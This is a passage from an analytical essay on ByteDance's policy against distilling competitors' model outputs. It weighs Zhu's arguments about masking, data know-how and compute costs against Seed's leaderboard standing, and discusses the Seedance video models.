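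ByteDance is working on models of this kind. In 2025 it released four small models called Ouro, which run each token through the same layers several times before writing anything. Later that year it developed Recycler, which reuses the numbers computed for earlier tokens so that less information is lost when the reasoning is put into words. This extra computation produces no text for a student model to copy. 邓 and 张 mention reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has an architecture similar to Ouro's, so Zhu's forecast may already be coming true.

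But a model that reasons silently still has to write the program, the search query or the command that edits a file. A student model needs those outputs to learn coding or tool use, so illegible reasoning would protect a competitor's skill in mathematics more than its skill in those areas. And if traces are about to become useless, a company could just as well decide to collect them now. Zhu's point works better as a warning about dependence, because a team that had built its methods around other companies' traces would have to start again without them.

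### How distilled data can hide a weak base model

Zhu gave more weight to a different problem. He said that if a team adds several trillion tokens of good distilled data in post-training, its model improves quickly, but the team can no longer tell how good its pretraining was.

To see how this could happen, imagine that a team has two base models. It trained B on web text that it had cleaned with a new method, and A on text cleaned in the old way. It then tests both on 500 problems, with these invented results:

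| Post-training | Base model A | Base model B |
|---|---|---|
| the team's own data only | 40% | 50% |
| the same, plus a competitor's answers | 71% | 72% |

The first row shows that the new cleaning method probably works, since chance alone would rarely produce a ten-point gap on 500 problems. In the second row, both models have learned the same ways of solving the problems from the competitor's answers, and both now score close to the teacher. A one-point gap on 500 problems is too small to distinguish from chance, and the team would need about 32,000 problems to detect it reliably, treating the scores as independent. The team might therefore abandon a method that works, which would make its next base model worse.

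Zhu didn't cite an experiment, and the studies from 2023 give his argument only limited support. In tests by Wang et al. and Gudibande et al., a stronger base model still did better after the same training. However, the largest training set in Gudibande et al. had 150 million tokens, and three trillion is 20,000 times as many. The masking Zhu described may appear only at that scale.

A team can also measure a base model before post-training begins. Zhu cited one such measurement in the same speech, saying that the pretraining loss of ByteDance's internal models had fallen fairly quickly in 2026. That loss measures how badly a model predicts text, and distilled data added later can't change it. But it is an average over all kinds of text, so engineers can't use it to predict which of two models will be better at programming after post-training. They could test that by giving each base model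 a trial round of post-training without the competitor's data.

So a team can avoid the masking with extra training runs and some discipline. But a team with a launch date has little reason to study the weaker version of its model when the stronger one is ready. Zhu's argument is therefore partly about how people behave under pressure, which Zhu would know about from leading Project Seed in 2023.

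It doesn't explain why ByteDance allows self-distillation. Several trillion tokens from an older Seed model could hide the quality of a new base model in the same way.

### Learning how to make the data

A better explanation for that distinction is that a team knows how it made its own data. In 邓 and 张's summary of the talk, Zhu said that a team using distilled data without knowing how it was made loses the chance to explore and build up its own methods. The published text leaves out the part about not knowing how the data was made, but it also says that the team would not gain a coherent, complete body of experience.

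Citing industry guesses, Zhu said that the leading foreign labs may pretrain on nearly 200 trillion tokens, several times as many as Chinese companies use, and that models probably wrote at least half of them. By his figures, a lab might have to generate 1,000 trillion synthetic tokens to get 100 trillion good ones, discarding nine of every ten.

A company that distils such a lab's model sees only the finished answers, not the nine tenths the lab rejected, the prompts that produced the answers or the rules for choosing between them. It therefore can't easily make the next batch, or make data for a skill the teacher model lacks. A general objection to synthetic data seems misplaced here, and Zhu didn't make one. He treated the foreign labs' ability to produce it as an advantage ByteDance needs to match.

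高允毅 does make that objection, citing a 2024 study in *Nature* which found that models trained repeatedly on model-written text gradually lose rare knowledge. But a single round of distillation from a strong teacher, with the wrong answers removed, is much milder than repeated training on unfiltered text. 高允毅 also argues that a company that distils another's model has to adopt its tokenizer. That is true only when the student is trained to match the teacher's probabilities. A student trained on the teacher's text can keep its own tokenizer.

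### The case for a cold start

Researchers who spoke to Zhineng Yongxian defended distillation as a normal "cold start", a short round of training on good examples before reinforcement learning so that the model succeeds often enough to earn rewards. They said that without distillation, models are slow to develop coding skills and agent skills, which are the ability to carry out many-step tasks using software tools. Seed had given Seed-Coder this kind of cold start in 2025 by training it on DeepSeek-R1's solutions.

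The researchers and Zhu may be talking about very different amounts of data. Seed-Coder's cold start used thousands of examples. Even DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would total only 8 billion tokens at 10,000 tokens each, and three trillion tokens is 375 times that. Zhu's warning about masking is much less persuasive for a small cold start, because most of the improvement then comes from the team's own reinforcement learning.

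His concern about know-how still applies, but a team could use a competitor's examples to get started and learn to make its own afterwards. ByteDance could also use examples from an older Seed model, which its policy allows. It loses little by doing so where Seed is already strong, but more in coding, where Zhu admitted that AI had progressed faster than ByteDance expected.

Delay can also put a developer further behind, because a better coding model attracts more programmers, whose corrections and failed attempts show its developer what to fix in the next version. Zhu acknowledged that the leading labs get more high-value data from their users. Doubao gives ByteDance plenty of users, but a request for a recipe, for example, provides little data for improving a model's ability to repair software.

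AI商业评论's *张一鸣的10万亿参数大模型* (2026), a commentary critical of Zhang, goes further and argues that users who settle on a competitor will be hard to win back, but its own evidence suggests the opposite. When Doubao introduced paid plans in May, one annoyed user proposed switching between Kimi and Zhipu's chatbot. If users move that easily, ByteDance could win them back with a better model, though it would still lack the data it missed in the meantime.

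### Where Seed stood

ByteDance released Seed2.1 on 23 June 2026. 杨 (2026), in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布*, relays the company's claims that the Pro version scored highest on GDPval, a test of professional work, and was in the top group on a new, difficult test for agents.

Users were less impressed. Arena, a public leaderboard, shows people two anonymous answers to the same request and asks which they prefer. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) gives its results for 27 July to 2 August, including these from the board for front-end development, which covers the parts of websites and apps that users see:

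| Model | Place | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2nd | 1676 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7th | 1586 |
| Seed-2.1 Pro (preview) | 19th | 1527 |

By the usual formula for such scores, people would prefer K3's work to Seed's about 70% of the time and GLM's about 58%. Seed is clearly behind, but it would still win many comparisons.

Chinese commentators more often say that Seed ranked 21st in the world. 高允毅 attributes this ranking to a general list by the testing company Artificial Analysis, with K3 second, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max fourth, GLM-5.2 seventh and DeepSeek V4 Flash eighth. Those four models hold the same places on Arena's front-end board, so Seed's ranking probably comes from a slightly later edition of that board. If so, it measures how well Seed builds web pages and is weak evidence of its general ability.

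Liang Rubo also conceded at the company-wide meeting on 6 August that the gap between ByteDance's language models and the leading foreign ones had widened somewhat, according to AI商业评论. Zhu said in December that the gap was still fairly large.

By late November, ByteDance's language models no longer appeared among the leading Chinese models on Arena. IT之家's list for the week of 23 to 29 November, which goes down to 27th place on the overall board and 30th on the front-end and agent boards, includes none of them. Either Seed ranked lower or Arena wasn't ranking it. The 30th-placed model on the front-end board scored 1637, well above Seed-2.1 Pro's score in the summer.

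But K3 had also fallen on that board, from second to 23rd, and GLM-5.2 was no longer listed. K3's score had dropped by only 18 points. It fell in rank mostly because newer models overtook it, which happens to any model within months, whatever its training data.

### Why the rankings can't give the price of the ban

Seed had ranked much higher earlier in the year. ByteDance's *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports that on 16 February its model was sixth on Arena's overall text board and third on the board for understanding images. According to Guixinren, management had already refused distillation twice by then. The refusal evidently didn't keep Seed out of the top ten, though it may have become a greater disadvantage as coding and agents grew more important.

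Employees told The Information that people inside ByteDance see the refusal as one reason its language models trail those of other Chinese labs. These insiders are in a good position to judge, but some may have wanted to distil and lost the argument. The gap Liang described is with foreign labs, and distillation might have narrowed it even if abstaining didn't cause it.

Seed's position has several other possible explanations. ByteDance trained largely on H20s, while the leading American labs had Blackwell chips. DoNews reported in April that more than 70 people had left Seed in about a year, 30 of them for Tencent, and in August that ByteDance had reorganised the department. AI商业评论 adds that the head of AI data and security had reportedly left. A comparison with K3 can't separate these factors from the effect of the ban. No one has established how much distillation contributed to K3 either,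 so it may not show what ByteDance gave up.

A proper test would compare two copies of the same Seed base model, one post-trained with a competitor's data and the other without it. Only ByteDance could run this test, and its policy forbids it.

ByteDance's video models show that it can compete with the best without an obvious rival model to distill. DeepLearning.AI's *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership* calls Seedance 2.0 state-of-the-art and reports that ByteDance offered it to paying users of its editing app CapCut in many countries as OpenAI prepared to close its own video generator, Sora. Seedance 2.5 followed on 31 July and doubled the length of a single clip to 30 seconds. A test in 钛媒体's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？* found that the videos were longer and steadier, but the details still fell short.

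This makes it hard to blame Seed's weakness in language on a general lack of talent or money. Zhang's argument would also predict this result if ByteDance built Seedance without competitors' outputs, but none of these reports establishes that it did. Video is an unusually favourable case, though. According to 高允毅, people post more than 80 million short videos a day on Douyin, so ByteDance has an enormous supply of human-made examples. It has no comparable supply of programmers' work. Because ByteDance is already ahead in video, it also has little to gain there from copying competitors.

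### Larger models and more data

ByteDance's alternative to distillation is to train much larger models on data it makes or buys. Zhu said the next Seed base model would have significantly more parameters, because small models do well on everyday tasks but reach their limit on rare and difficult ones. He also said ByteDance had put great effort into its own data pipelines and into buying data legally. It had not invested in any other general-purpose model company, he said, because it wanted to concentrate its resources.

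Those resources are large. 邓 and 张 cite a May Bloomberg report that management was considering capital spending of $70 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, about four times the 2025 figure. According to AI商业评论, the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had begun pretraining a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as K3. The work would take three to six months, and ByteDance had not decided whether to release the result. LatePost reported a planned size of more than 5 trillion parameters.

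AI商业评论 doubts that ByteDance can find enough text. It cites DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study, which found that a developer who doubles a model's parameters should also double its training data. The study's usual rule of thumb is 20 tokens per parameter, or 200 trillion tokens for a 10-trillion-parameter model. The research group Epoch AI estimates that people have publicly written only about 300 trillion tokens of good text. The rule comes from models that use all their parameters for every token, so a model built like K3 might need less data, but 200 trillion is the same order of magnitude as what Zhu said the leading labs already use.

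If ByteDance won't take synthetic data from competitors, it has to generate its own. Using a model like K3, with about 50 billion parameters active for each token, generating Zhu's 1,000 trillion tokens would take about 10^26 operations, at two operations per active parameter. That would take 100,000 H20s two and a half months at their full rated speed, and longer in practice because real speeds are much lower. The researchers who had wanted to substitute data for chips were right about the trade-off, because refusing other companies' data means ByteDance needs even more of the computing power it already lacks.

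Zhu said ByteDance was not certain to reach the world's leading level, and that it might "pay a heavy price" if it fell behind while insisting on its own research.
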